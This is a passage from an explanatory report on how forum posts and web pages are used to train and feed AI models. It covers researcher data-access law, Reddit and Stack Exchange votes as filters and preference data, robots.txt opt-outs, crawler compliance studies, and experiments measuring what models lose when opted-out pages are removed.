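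The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which the board of European data protection authorities adopted on 17 September, use similar reasoning about children. They allow a platform's duty to protect minors under the DSA to serve as a legal basis for using personal data, if the platform shows the use is necessary and proportionate. But they have no section on researcher access, so neither side can cite them as a ruling on Article 40.

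Platforms have fewer grounds to object to sharing public data, since anyone can already see the posts. A follower threshold protects some people, because an account with 150 followers is more likely to belong to a private individual than to a politician. Meta evidently no longer thinks this protection requires a threshold of 25,000 followers. A rule against publishing names or quoting small accounts would protect such people without hiding their posts from research.

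### The United Kingdom and the United States

British researchers have no equivalent right. A taskforce funded by Smart Data Research UK, a public research programme, reported on the problem in 2026. The report's lead author, Boutopoulou, uses the protection of teenagers as an example in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026). In August, Meta agreed to default time limits and restrictions on late-night use for American teenagers as part of a settlement that still needed court approval. The British government said it expected similar protections in the UK. Boutopoulou asks who could then independently establish whether the measures worked.

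The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations that require online services to give researchers information about online safety, but it does not itself give anyone access. In the meantime, British academics can apply under the DSA, since applicants need not be based in the EU, as Weller notes. They must study risks in the EU, so a London team could ask for data on Dutch teenagers using Instagram but not on British ones.

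The United States has no federal law that entitles researchers to platform data. Senators from both parties introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2022 and again in 2023, but Congress did not pass it. Under the bill, the National Science Foundation would have reviewed research proposals, and platforms would have had to supply data to the projects it approved. American researchers therefore depend on what platforms choose to offer and on court rulings about scraping, though they can also apply for data in Europe if they study risks there.

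## What public conversations contributed to AI models

Researchers in the EU can claim platform data only if they study a danger to society. AI developers faced no such condition when they collected public posts, which they have used in three ways. Models learn language and facts from the text of the posts. Readers' votes help developers choose good pages from the rest of the web. Votes also show which of two answers people preferred, so developers can train a model to match those preferences. The best-documented examples date from before 2025.

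### Posts as text to predict

In pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text, and each prediction leads to a small adjustment of its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In a forum thread, the next words are often a reply. To predict the answer to a question about yellowing tomato leaves, a model has to learn something about tomatoes and learn that answers often follow questions. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's early model GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) speculated that a large enough model would learn to perform tasks from such examples in ordinary text.

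Some dataset builders chose sources because they contained conversation. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) combines 22 sources into 825 GiB (about 886 GB) of English text, and six of those sources consist mainly of people talking or writing to each other.

| Source | Kind of text | Size (GiB) | Share of training mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | Questions and answers | 32.2 | 5.13% |
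| OpenSubtitles | Film and television dialogue | 13.0 | 1.55% |
| Ubuntu IRC | Live chat about the Ubuntu operating system | 5.5 | 0.88% |
| Hacker News | Comments on technology news | 3.9 | 0.62% |
| YouTube Subtitles | Captions written by people | 3.7 | 0.60% |
| Enron Emails | Staff email from a bankrupt company | 0.9 | 0.14% |

These sources supplied about 9% of the mix, including about 6.6% from forums and chat logs. Gao and colleagues included Stack Exchange, the network of sites to which Stack Overflow belongs, hoping to improve models' answers to questions on subjects from programming to Buddhism. They valued the Ubuntu logs for their spontaneity. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) justifies using the same logs on the practical ground that many people now use language models through chat products.

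It is unclear how much conversational back-and-forth helps in training models. The Dolma team preferred separate comments to whole threads, which suggests that good replies may be useful even without the surrounding discussion.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) includes only text in the public domain or under open licences, which excluded both Reddit and Hacker News. After cleaning, about 7% of its 1,838 GB came from public conversations: 89.7 GB from Stack Exchange, 40.4 GB from discussions on the code-hosting site GitHub and 5.3 GB from Ubuntu's chat logs.

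Stack Exchange made its data harder to collect in July 2024, when it moved its free files behind a login. The new download tool left out many questions that were still visible on the sites and had no files for sites that had shut down. Kandpal and colleagues filled the gaps by combining the last official files with copies volunteers had uploaded that December.

### Votes as a filter for web pages

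Radford and colleagues wanted a large, varied collection of web pages for GPT-2, but many of the pages in Common Crawl were unintelligible and paying people to sort them would have cost too much. They used Reddit's voters instead:

1. They listed the links to other websites that people had posted on Reddit up to December 2017.
2. They kept links whose posts had at least 3 karma, Reddit's name for its score.
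3. They downloaded the linked pages and extracted the text.
4. They removed duplicates and Wikipedia articles, and cleaned up the rest.

The 45 million links yielded WebText, a dataset of about 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-2 was therefore trained on pages that Reddit users had recommended, but the dataset was not designed to include the users' own comments.

Reddit scores start at one, as the scoring rule in *VPO* (2024) shows, so a link needed only two more upvotes than downvotes to reach the score of three required for GPT-2's training data. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes the votes as a sign that readers found a link interesting, "whether educational or funny". GPT-2 beat the best published results on seven of eight language-modelling tests, but the filter cannot fully explain this, since the model also had more than ten times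 as many parameters as its predecessor and trained on more than ten times as much data.

OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages selected using Reddit votes, made up 10% of The Pile, a larger share than all of the dataset's forum and chat text combined.

For *DataComp-LM* (2024), researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise good web pages, using 200,000 examples of good text and 200,000 random web pages. Half the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of machine-written instructions and answers. The other half came from r/ExplainLikeImFive, where people ask for simple explanations. Each of these combined a question with its highest-scoring answer. The researchers then used the classifier to score billions of web pages by how closely they resembled the good examples, and kept the highest-scoring pages.

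This filter is still in use. *GneissWeb* (2025) reuses it, and *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes it as an established method. But it partly favors pages that read like Reddit posts. According to *Predictive Data Selection* (2025), the features that most strongly raise a page's score include "ELI5", the subreddit's abbreviation, and "Edit:", which Reddit users write before a later addition. In *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025), a classifier trained in the same way rated some nonsensical scripts as certainly high-quality text and some well-written, informative pages as certainly not.

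### Votes as preference data

Pretraining teaches a model to continue both good and bad text. To steer it towards good answers, developers can train a preference model to score answers, then reward the main model for answers that score well. A preference model learns from preference data, which are records of which of two answers people liked better. Hiring people to make these comparisons is expensive, but forums had already collected millions of votes for free.

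Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested whether forum votes could reduce the need for paid comparisons. Working at Anthropic, they trained preference models first on public data and then on a small set of comparisons made for a particular task. For Stack Exchange they calculated an answer's score as follows:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked had accepted the answer

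An answer with a negative vote total scored −1. Suppose that three people answer the question about tomato leaves, with these invented votes:

| Answer | Posted | Upvotes | Accepted? | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | After ten minutes | 30 | No | log₂(31) = 4.95, rounded to 5 | 5 |
| B | The next day | 6 | Yes | log₂(7) = 2.81, rounded to 3, plus 1 | 4 |
| C | Two years later | 1 | No | log₂(2) = 1 | 1 |

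The scores give three ranked pairs: A beats B, A beats C and B beats C. Askell and colleagues drew one pair from each question and skipped questions whose answers all had the same score. The logarithm keeps small differences in upvotes from counting, so answers with 30 and 35 upvotes would both score 5.

The preference model assigns its own number, r, to each answer in a pair. Training reduces this quantity, known as the loss:

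loss = ln(1 + e^(r of the worse answer − r of the better answer))

The loss is 0.69 if the model scores the two answers equally, 0.13 if it scores the better answer 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores the better answer 2 points lower. Over millions of pairs, the model learns to give higher scores to the kind of answer that voters liked.

Askell and colleagues prepared 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange, 1.4 million from Wikipedia and 1.1 million from Pushshift's copy of Reddit. For the Wikipedia pairs, they treated a page as better after an editor reversed suspected vandalism. They took Reddit comments only from 50 subreddits that they believed had the best data, such as r/askscience, r/gardening and r/Showerthoughts. r/AskReddit was not one of them, so the data could not have included replies to the *Rogue One* question.

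The extra training helped most when task-specific comparisons were scarce. With only 500 comparisons, it clearly improved models with more than about a billion parameters but did little for smaller ones. The benefit shrank with 5,000 comparisons.

Askell and colleagues got better results when they replaced the ranking within each pair with separate labels, "good" for the better answer and "bad" for the worse one. With 500 task-specific comparisons, this raised accuracy by about five percentage points on average. They suggest that a model that has learned one community's detailed ranking has to unlearn some of it for a different task.

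### What upvotes measure

In the tomato example, answer A may have won because it came first. Stack Exchange shows the accepted answer at the top and the others in order of votes, so an early leader gets more readers and then more votes. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), a study of human judgement that includes 12,202 Stack Overflow examples, lists the order of answers and the accepted mark as possible sources of bias.

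On Reddit too, a post's position affects whether users interact with it, though studies disagree about how much. According to *Consumers and Curators* (2017), users were about four times as likely to interact with the top post in a list as with the tenth. *Predicting User-Interactions on Reddit* (2017), which followed 186 users, found only a small effect on the front page but a clearer one inside subreddits.

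The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta released in 2022, reduces this problem. It contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a comment is labeled as preferred only if it was posted later than the other and still has a higher score. That rule would exclude all three tomato pairs, because the earlier answer has more votes in each. If C had overtaken B, that pair would be included. The rule still can't identify a correct late answer that hardly anyone saw.

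Votes can mislead for reasons other than timing. A joke can get more upvotes than a careful explanation, and readers may upvote a claim because they agree with it. Popular threads also attract more votes and produce many more possible pairs. Researchers who use the Stanford data commonly limit each post to five pairs, as in *VPO*, so that a few busy threads do not dominate the training data.

Voters are also a small and unusual group. *Cura* (2023) reports that, in a sample of Reddit users who had made their votes public, the most active 10% cast 86% of the votes. These users may not be typical, but models trained on scores probably reflect the tastes of a minority of readers.

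### What developers disclose now

Commercial developers describe their training data in broad categories. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, lists public web pages, data from third parties, work by paid contractors, conversations that users had agreed to let it use, and text the company generated itself. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5, from August 2025, gives a similar list. Neither company discloses how much forum text it trained on, so outsiders cannot calculate how far contractors' work and users' chats have replaced it. Meta and X do confirm that they train on their own users' posts.

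Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, including the main websites they scraped. These summaries can show that a developer collected forum pages, but not how much those pages helped the model.

The Allen Institute for AI, which built Dolma, gives far more detail about a current model. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens with no separate forum source. Common Crawl supplied 76% of the tokens, and the rest came mostly from academic papers and code. The Common Crawl pages may still include some forum threads.

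Reddit posts returned in a later stage, called midtraining, in which the model was trained on 100 billion tokens chosen more carefully. The developers picked academic subreddits and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite posts and their comments as multiple-choice questions, which supplied 5.9 billion tokens. Reddit's identifiable share of the text in both stages combined was therefore about 0.1%, compared with nearly 3% in Dolma.

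Machine-written or machine-rewritten text made up about 57% of the midtraining mix, according to the developers' labels. But midtraining used far less text than pretraining, so this came to only about 1% of all the training text, most of which people wrote even though the recipe relies on synthetic data.

Much of the synthetic material also began as human writing. The developers made it by rewriting Reddit threads, Wikipedia passages, mathematical web pages and computer code. Developers can train on these rewrites instead of the original posts, but they still depend on people having written the originals.

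Developers used to rely on Reddit votes alone to choose examples of good text for quality filters, but they now use chatbot conversations too. Olmo 3's developers trained its filter on r/ExplainLikeImFive answers, as before, but added WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT, and a second set of chat data. The filter's scores helped determine which web pages to leave out of the model's training data and which to include up to seven times.

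AI models now do some of the judging too. In UltraFeedback, another dataset used in *VPO*, OpenAI's GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10. This avoids the problem of early posting but replaces voters' preferences with the model's.

### Reading posts at answer time

A chatbot can also use a post that was never in its training data. Suppose someone asks what people thought of the ending of a film that opened last week. The model's parameters contain nothing about it, so the chatbot has to retrieve the information:

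1. The chatbot turns the question into a search query and sends it to a search engine or a platform's API.
2. The search returns recent posts.
3. The chatbot's software copies their text into the model's input, next to the question.
4. The model writes an answer from that text, often with links.

The parameters do not change, and the model will need to search again for the next person who asks.

| | Training on posts | Retrieving posts |
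|---|---|---|
| What the model keeps | Changed parameters | Nothing after the conversation |
| How recent the posts can be | Usually months old at release | Minutes or hours old |
| If an author deletes a post | Developers cannot easily remove its influence | It can disappear once the search index updates |
| Credit to the author | Rarely possible | A link is possible |
| If the platform ends access | Old copies still work | New posts stop arriving |

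The test post in Reddit's lawsuit against Perplexity is an example of retrieval, because nobody could have trained a new model on it within hours. Reddit's agreement with OpenAI covers both uses, since it gives OpenAI real-time access to posts through Reddit's API and lets it show them in ChatGPT.

### Whether models still need forum data

Reddit has told investors that it expects its conversations to keep improving leading models. The company also argues that discussion among people will become more valuable as machines write more of the web. Its lawsuit against Anthropic cites the 2021 experiments. O'Brien (2025) reports in *Reddit sues Anthropic for allegedly sneaking user comments to train Claude AI* that the 2021 paper identified the subreddits with the highest-quality data. This slightly overstates the paper's claim, because Askell and colleagues chose the subreddits by their own judgement.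 Their results are good evidence that votes were useful in 2021, when there were few alternatives, but little evidence about today's models.

One argument that forum data matters less is that developers can gain a lot by choosing better from text they already have. For *Organize the Web* (2025), researchers sorted web pages by topic and format and trained small models on different proportions of each. The best proportions raised the average score on nine standard tests from 51.6 to 54.6 without adding any new source.

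Experiments with Olmo 3 tested Reddit's contribution more directly. The developers continued training a model on 10 billion tokens, half of them quiz questions that a machine had written from Reddit posts, and compared it with one trained only on web pages. The Reddit version scored over two points higher on multiple-choice tests outside science and three points higher on MMLU, a broad academic exam. However, synthetic questions from Nemotron-CC, a dataset built from Common Crawl, raised the non-science scores by 1.9 points, so Reddit's advantage over ordinary web pages nearly disappeared when a machine rewrote both as questions. Some of the gain probably came from practising the format of the tests.

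Kandpal and colleagues provide some evidence that informal writing is still useful for training AI models. They trained identical small models on several datasets. The model trained only on openly licensed text did best on academic knowledge, but it did significantly worse on three tests of everyday common sense than models trained on The Pile or on ordinary web pages. They suggest that the openly licensed data had too few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sports. The Pile had no separate collection of Reddit posts either, so missing Reddit data alone cannot explain the gap.

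A developer that already has the old posts and a large web crawl would probably not make its models much more capable in general by buying the same archive again. New posts are harder to replace. A model cannot work out from older text whether last week's software update broke people's printers, and neither synthetic data nor a paid expert will help until somebody has reported the problem. Developers need new posts mostly for retrieval, which is consistent with Google and OpenAI paying for a continuing supply.

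These experiments used small models or measured exam-style knowledge, and none tested advice on illness, money or relationships, which people often seek from both forums and chatbots. A better test would be to train two large models that are identical except that one has no forum pages in its training data, then compare their answers to such questions. A company would benefit from running that test before renegotiating a licence, but it has little reason to publish the result.

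## Restrictions on crawling and the supply of training data

Reddit's 2024 ban on crawlers was part of a wider move by websites to restrict the collection of their pages for AI training. After OpenAI announced in August 2023 that its crawler, GPTBot, would obey robots.txt, many websites added rules against it, and then against other AI companies' crawlers. Developers who obey these rules can no longer collect new pages from those sites, though any older copies remain. Researchers have measured how much text the rules cover, how often crawlers ignore them, and whether models trained without the pages perform worse.

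### The 2024 audit

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, audited 14,000 web domains behind three public training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. All three draw mainly on Common Crawl. The audit worked as follows:

1. The team listed the 2,000 domains that had supplied the most tokens to each dataset. The lists overlapped, leaving about 3,950 domains.
2. It drew another 10,000 domains at random from the 10.1 million that appear in all three datasets.
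3. It used the Wayback Machine to collect monthly copies of each domain's robots.txt file and terms of service, from January 2016 to April 2024.
4. It counted a domain as fully restricted if its robots.txt closed the whole site to at least one crawler run by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl or the Internet Archive.
5. It worked out what share of each dataset's tokens came from those domains.

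In mid-2023, fully restricted domains supplied about 1% of the tokens. By April 2024 their share had risen to between 5% and 7%. In C4 it was about 5% overall, but more than 28% among the largest and most actively maintained sources. News sites, forums and social media accounted for most of the rise.

A site counts as "fully restricted" even if it bans only one company's crawler. Among C4's largest sources, sites that banned OpenAI's crawlers held 25.9% of the tokens, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta. These percentages estimate how much of C4 a crawler that complied with the restrictions could not collect again. The restrictions removed nothing from C4 itself, whose pages date from April 2019.

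The audit also found that terms of service restricted 45% of C4. This number is less certain, because software classified the terms and the team extrapolated from samples. A related estimate in the paper, 43%, has a 95% confidence interval from 28% to 58%. Many of the clauses ban crawling in general, and clauses that name generative AI became common only in 2024. Crawlers do not process terms of service, and American courts hesitate to hold logged-out visitors to them. The 45% is therefore a better measure of what site owners want than of how much content crawlers can no longer collect.

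### How 5% and 28% can both be true

The two robots.txt figures cover different parts of C4. The dataset draws on 15.9 million domains, and most of its text comes from small sites that rarely restrict crawlers. In the audit's random sample, 3.4% of domains had a fully restrictive robots.txt.

Suppose that C4 contained just 10,000 tokens and that its largest sources had supplied 700 of them:

| Part of the dataset | Tokens | Share restricted | Restricted tokens |
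|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sources | 700 | 28% | 196 |
| All other sites | 9,300 | 3.4% | 316 |
| Whole dataset | 10,000 | 5.1% | 512 |

The 700 is an invented number, chosen so that the sum comes out near 5%, and the calculation treats a share of domains as a share of tokens. But any dataset with a small, heavily restricted part and a large, mostly open part will give a similar result.

News sites, encyclopedias, forums and social media make up about 73% of the largest sources, while personal pages, company sites, blogs and shops make up nearly all the rest of the web. If the large sites have better text, a developer who lost a quarter of them might notice, even though 95% of all tokens remained.

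### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Later counts give very different rates because they cover different sites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, fetched the robots.txt files of the million most visited websites in September 2025. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million sites in Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, reports Cloudflare's own figures. Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for more than a fifth of web domains.

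| Date | Sites | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 2,000 largest sources of each AI dataset (Longpre and colleagues) | At least one listed crawler fully blocked | 26.5% |
| April 2024 | Random domains from the same datasets | The same | 3.4% |
| September 2025 | 1,000 most visited sites (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | GPTBot fully blocked | 25.2% |
| September 2025 | Million most visited sites | The same | 10.6% |
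| September 2026 | Cloudflare's customers (Rijo) | AI training blocked | 17% |
| October 2026 | Five national webs (Lawenda) | Any opt-out from AI training | 0.7% to 3.8% |

The rows do not form a trend. They do agree that popular sites refuse AI crawlers far more often than ordinary ones.

Many sites run on platforms that generate robots.txt for their customers. Lawenda found that software vendors' default settings produced 78% of the opt-outs in Czechia and 71% in Slovakia, largely because of a single e-commerce platform, Shoptet. In the other three countries the share was 15% to 20%. When a vendor opted its customers out by default, 60% to 95% of its sites had the opt-out, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on.

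In the EU, the right to refuse text and data mining belongs to the rights holder, so it matters whether a site's owner or its platform chose the crawling rules. A shop owner who has never opened the settings has not made a decision about AI training, even though the site's robots.txt file appears to record one. Other owners may object to AI training but use a platform that never asks for their preference.

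More reliable news sites are also more likely to block AI crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti matched news sites to ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades outlets, and found that 55.4% of those rated high for factual reporting and 3.7% of those rated low blocked GPTBot. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) describes a similar gap. According to Lawenda's account of the study, 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file disallow at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

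A developer who obeys robots.txt could therefore end up with a worse mix of news. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 portions of FineWeb, a cleaned English dataset made from Common Crawl, and found that highly rated outlets' share of the tokens fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. They could not show that blocking caused the fall, and news is a tiny part of the dataset in both years. They found no general decline in quality. The share of FineWeb text that a classifier scored as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then.

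### How often crawlers ignore the rules

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, ran the largest controlled test of whether bots comply with robots.txt. They logged visits to 36 websites at Duke University over 40 days in early 2025 and identified 130 self-declared bots. On one busy site, they made the robots.txt file stricter every two weeks, and compliance fell as the rules tightened. Crawlers for search-engine marketing firms complied most, and ordinary search crawlers were among the least compliant. AI crawlers fell in between, but those that fed AI search engines rarely fetched the file.

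Kim and colleagues also describe a smaller, earlier experiment in which seven AI bots visited a test site. The operators of six had promised to respect robots.txt, and those bots did. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had made no such promise, and its bot ignored the file.

Figures from TollBit, a content-licensing startup, are less reassuring. *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26% of AI bot requests violated robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3.3%. By the fourth quarter the share was 30%, and ChatGPT was the worst offender, Digiday reported. In the first half of 2026, about 15% of the page-fetching agents TollBit identified in Europe had reached disallowed pages, according to PPC Land (2026). That figure covers one kind of bot in one region, so it does not show that compliance improved. TollBit gains customers when publishers believe that robots.txt has failed.

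The two sets of results are easier to reconcile when training crawlers are considered separately from programs that fetch pages to answer a user's question. The well-known training crawlers mostly behaved as their operators had promised when researchers tested them. Much of the recorded noncompliance comes from search and page-fetching bots. OpenAI, for example, uses GPTBot for training and ChatGPT-User to open pages during conversations, so a site that disallows only GPTBot does not disallow ChatGPT-User. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that if a developer trains on its users' chats, a page fetched by a bot like ChatGPT-User could still reach the training data.

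These studies can provide little information about crawlers that hide their identity. Kim and colleagues found bots using other bots' names. According to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new access protocol, Cloudflare reported in August 2025 that Perplexity had used undeclared identities and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that disallowed its declared crawler. Perplexity disputed the account.

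### What the newer tools can enforce

Robots.txt has two weaknesses that the newer tools try to fix. First, it identifies crawlers by name, so a site owner has to know every crawler and cannot refuse a use such as training. Owners also get the names wrong. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5% of sites disallowed "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", names that Anthropic says it does not use, but did not block its real crawler, ClaudeBot. Second, the file works only if crawler operators choose to obey it.

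Several projects tackle the first weakness by letting owners state which uses they allow. Cloudflare introduced Content Signals in September 2025. An owner who welcomes search engines but refuses training adds this line to robots.txt:

`Content-Signal: search=yes,ai-train=no`

In 2025 the IETF set up a working group on AI preferences. The group is writing a common vocabulary for stating preferences about how AI systems use content, and a standard way to attach those statements to a site or a single page. It missed its target of finishing by August 2025. With a common standard, crawlers would not have to interpret several competing formats, but their operators could still choose to ignore it.

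Really Simple Licensing (RSL), launched in September 2025 with backers including Reddit, Yahoo and Medium, lets site owners set licence terms and prices for their pages. A line in robots.txt directs crawlers to a file of terms, which can offer pages for free, require credit, or require payment each time a crawler fetches a page or a model uses one in an answer. The file cannot collect payment, but it may help an owner prove in court that a crawler's operator knew the terms. Reddit would still not own its users' posts.

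Cloudflare's blocking tools deal with the second weakness. Because its servers stand between a website and its visitors, they can refuse to deliver a page. In July 2025 the company began blocking AI training crawlers by default on new domains and launched a private test of Pay Per Crawl, in which its servers can reply with the web's long-standing 402 code, "Payment Required", instead of the page. A year later, The Next Web (2026) reported that the company was shifting towards payment when an AI answer uses a page.

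Blocking is harder when one crawler does two jobs. Google, Apple and Microsoft each use a single crawler to gather pages for search and for training, so an owner who shuts it out disappears from their search results. In July 2026 Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, announced that from 15 September Cloudflare would block these crawlers for every customer who had chosen to block training. The company dropped that plan on the day. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) introduced a setting called Disallow AI Training, which treats the two groups of companies differently:

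- Cloudflare's network blocks crawlers that only gather training data, including those of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.
- It admits the Google, Apple and Microsoft crawlers for search, and writes a request not to train into the site's robots.txt.

Once Google's crawler has the page, the owner has to trust Google to honour the request. Rijo reports that Microsoft will not read the new rule until early 2027. Owners can still choose a stricter setting that blocks everybody, but fewer than 1% of Cloudflare's sites refuse search crawlers.

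| Tool | What an owner can express | What happens if a crawler disregards it |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Which crawlers may visit which pages | Nothing automatic |
| Content Signals, IETF preferences | Which uses are allowed | Nothing automatic; may count as a legal opt-out in the EU |
| RSL | Licence terms and prices | Nothing, unless the site's network checks for a licence |
| Cloudflare's blocking | Which kinds of crawler may enter | The page does not load, if Cloudflare recognises the crawler |
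| Pay Per Crawl | A price for each fetch | The crawler gets a 402 reply and no page |

Of these measures, only Cloudflare's block stops a crawler. It works best on operators who identify themselves, and it cannot control what happens to a page after delivery.

### Training with and without the opted-out pages

If many good sources refuse AI crawlers, models trained without them should be worse. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* using FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational. FineWeb is built from Common Crawl, which had followed each site's rules on the day it visited, but many sites had since changed those rules. Fan and colleagues therefore removed every page that, by January 2025, disallowed any of about a dozen AI crawlers. This removed 8% of the tokens.

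They then trained two models of the same design, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens. One model's tokens came from the full dataset, and the other's came from the dataset without the opted-out pages. Across ten standard tests, the first averaged 42.5 and the second 42.8. A third model, trained after also removing 1,158 news sites that held about another 4% of the tokens, averaged 42.6.

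The reduced dataset's small lead is probably due to chance. It comes from a single test, WinoGrande, which measures whether a model can tell which noun a pronoun refers to. The model trained on the reduced dataset scored 57.5 on it, and the model trained on the full dataset scored 52.2. On the other nine tests, the model trained on the full dataset was slightly ahead, 41.4 to 41.1.

The model trained on the reduced data was, however, worse at facts that Wikipedia presents in tables and lists, and at rejecting false statements written to fool language models. Fan and colleagues suggest that scientific and medical sites supply many of the tables, and that newspaper articles help models resist falsehoods.

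In a second experiment, researchers took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, adding back one group of opted-out sites at a time.

| Text added in the last stage | PubMedQA (biomedical research) | Public health and science facts |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted pages only | 61.4 | 44.5 |
| Plus opted-out news sites | 61.2 | 44.7 |
| Plus opted-out medical sites | 63.0 | 46.9 |
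| Plus opted-out maths and science sites | 61.6 | 45.6 |

Adding medical sites such as WebMD and Healthline raised both scores more than the other additions did. The gain was modest, and in a shorter version of the experiment one of the two scores fell slightly. Still, the gain is plausible, because a few publishers produce much of the careful medical writing on the web.

The study's closest test of forum data was its maths and science group, which included Stack Exchange. Adding that group back did not change the score on SciQ, a set of school and introductory college science questions. But SciQ's questions come from textbooks, so the score may not reflect what a model learns from Stack Exchange, where people bring problems that textbooks do not cover.

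The experiment does not test most of what forums are useful for. A filter for educational text removes a lot of ordinary conversation before training starts, and none of the tests involved advice or chat. The experiment also cannot show what a model will lose if a crawler gets nothing new from a site for five years. Common Crawl collected the opted-out pages in FineWeb-Edu before their owners objected, so the comparison only shows what a model loses without a site's old pages.

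Opting out through robots.txt also failed to remove all of a publisher's work. Fan and colleagues found runs of 50 words shared with New York Times articles in 0.354% of documents in the full dataset and 0.267% in the reduced one. Some of the text remained because other sites had quoted or republished the articles. This helps explain why removing news made so little difference.

The models were also very small by current standards. Fan and colleagues say that larger models memorise more readily, so the gap might grow with size. *Apertus* (2025) describes much larger models, also from Switzerland, whose developers applied present-day opt-outs to older pages in the same way. The project shows that developers can follow the stricter rule at scale, but they did not train a matching model on all the pages to measure any loss in performance.

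### Whether closure favours the largest AI companies

Critics argue that closing off data protects the companies that are already ahead. OpenAI and Google copied the web while it was open and can afford licences now, and Google, Meta and xAI belong to groups that own large platforms. Newcomers have none of these advantages. Some parts of this argument are stronger than others.

Many of the early copies are public, which reduces the advantage of holding them. Anyone can download Common Crawl's archives, FineWeb or Pushshift's Reddit torrents. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimate that over 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 come from domains that now block Common Crawl, and those tokens remain in the dataset. The disadvantage falls on scrupulous developers, because a company that trains on everything it already has keeps pages that Apertus's developers excluded.

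The cost of licensing data may favour large AI companies. Google and OpenAI license Reddit's posts, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that The Wall Street Journal, The Times, Bild, Le Monde and others allow OpenAI's crawlers while disallowing other companies'. Smaller companies can also sign deals, as the French company Mistral did with the news agency Agence France-Presse in 2025. But each deal covers one source, and a newcomer would need dozens to match OpenAI's access. There is no full public count of the deals or their prices, so it is hard to say how far smaller firms are shut out.

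Blocking crawlers by name once helped small developers, because site owners had heard of OpenAI and not of its rivals. In the 2024 audit, sites restricted OpenAI six times as much as Meta and five times as much as Cohere, a smaller Canadian company, measured by tokens in C4's largest sources. Small developers' advantage shrinks as blocking moves from named crawlers to whole categories, as it has at Cloudflare. They also rely on Common Crawl, which faced as many restrictions in the audit as Anthropic did.

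Owning a platform gives a company the most secure advantage in obtaining training data. Meta and X train on their own users' posts, and X forbids others to train on its posts, a restriction that careful crawling cannot overcome. Owning a search engine also helps. Lee and Becker argue that combined crawlers let established search companies collect training data from sites that dare not block them, and that this tempts newcomers to evade the rules. Cloudflare has a business interest in making this argument, but its retreat in September supports it. For customers who refuse training, Cloudflare now blocks OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers but only asks Google not to train on their content.

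Other developers have still built capable models. Kandpal and colleagues, who compiled the openly licensed Common Pile, used it to train models with 7 billion parameters that performed about as well as Meta's 2023 Llama models of the same size. A newcomer without licence deals can therefore build a respectable small model, though only by the standards of 2023, which the field has long since passed. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot release far stronger models whose weights (the trained parameters) anybody can download. Their success suggests that exclusive access to Western platforms is not essential for a strong general model. It is weaker evidence that a developer who obeys robots.txt can keep up, because these companies disclose little about their training data.

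Data is also only one cost of entry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, well above what Google reportedly pays Reddit in a year. Closing platform data probably adds to the largest companies' lead mainly in search and in answering questions about recent events, because these require fresh posts and the platforms can choose who buys them.

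### Crawls for research

Rules written against AI companies also block people unconnected with those companies. A robots.txt file does not distinguish between crawlers by how their data will be used, and Common Crawl supplies data for commercial models, archives and linguistics projects. Its organisers say that more than 10,000 research articles cite it. In the 2024 audit, sites that blocked any of the other organisations on the list also blocked Common Crawl 83.4% of the time and the Internet Archive 32.3% of the time.

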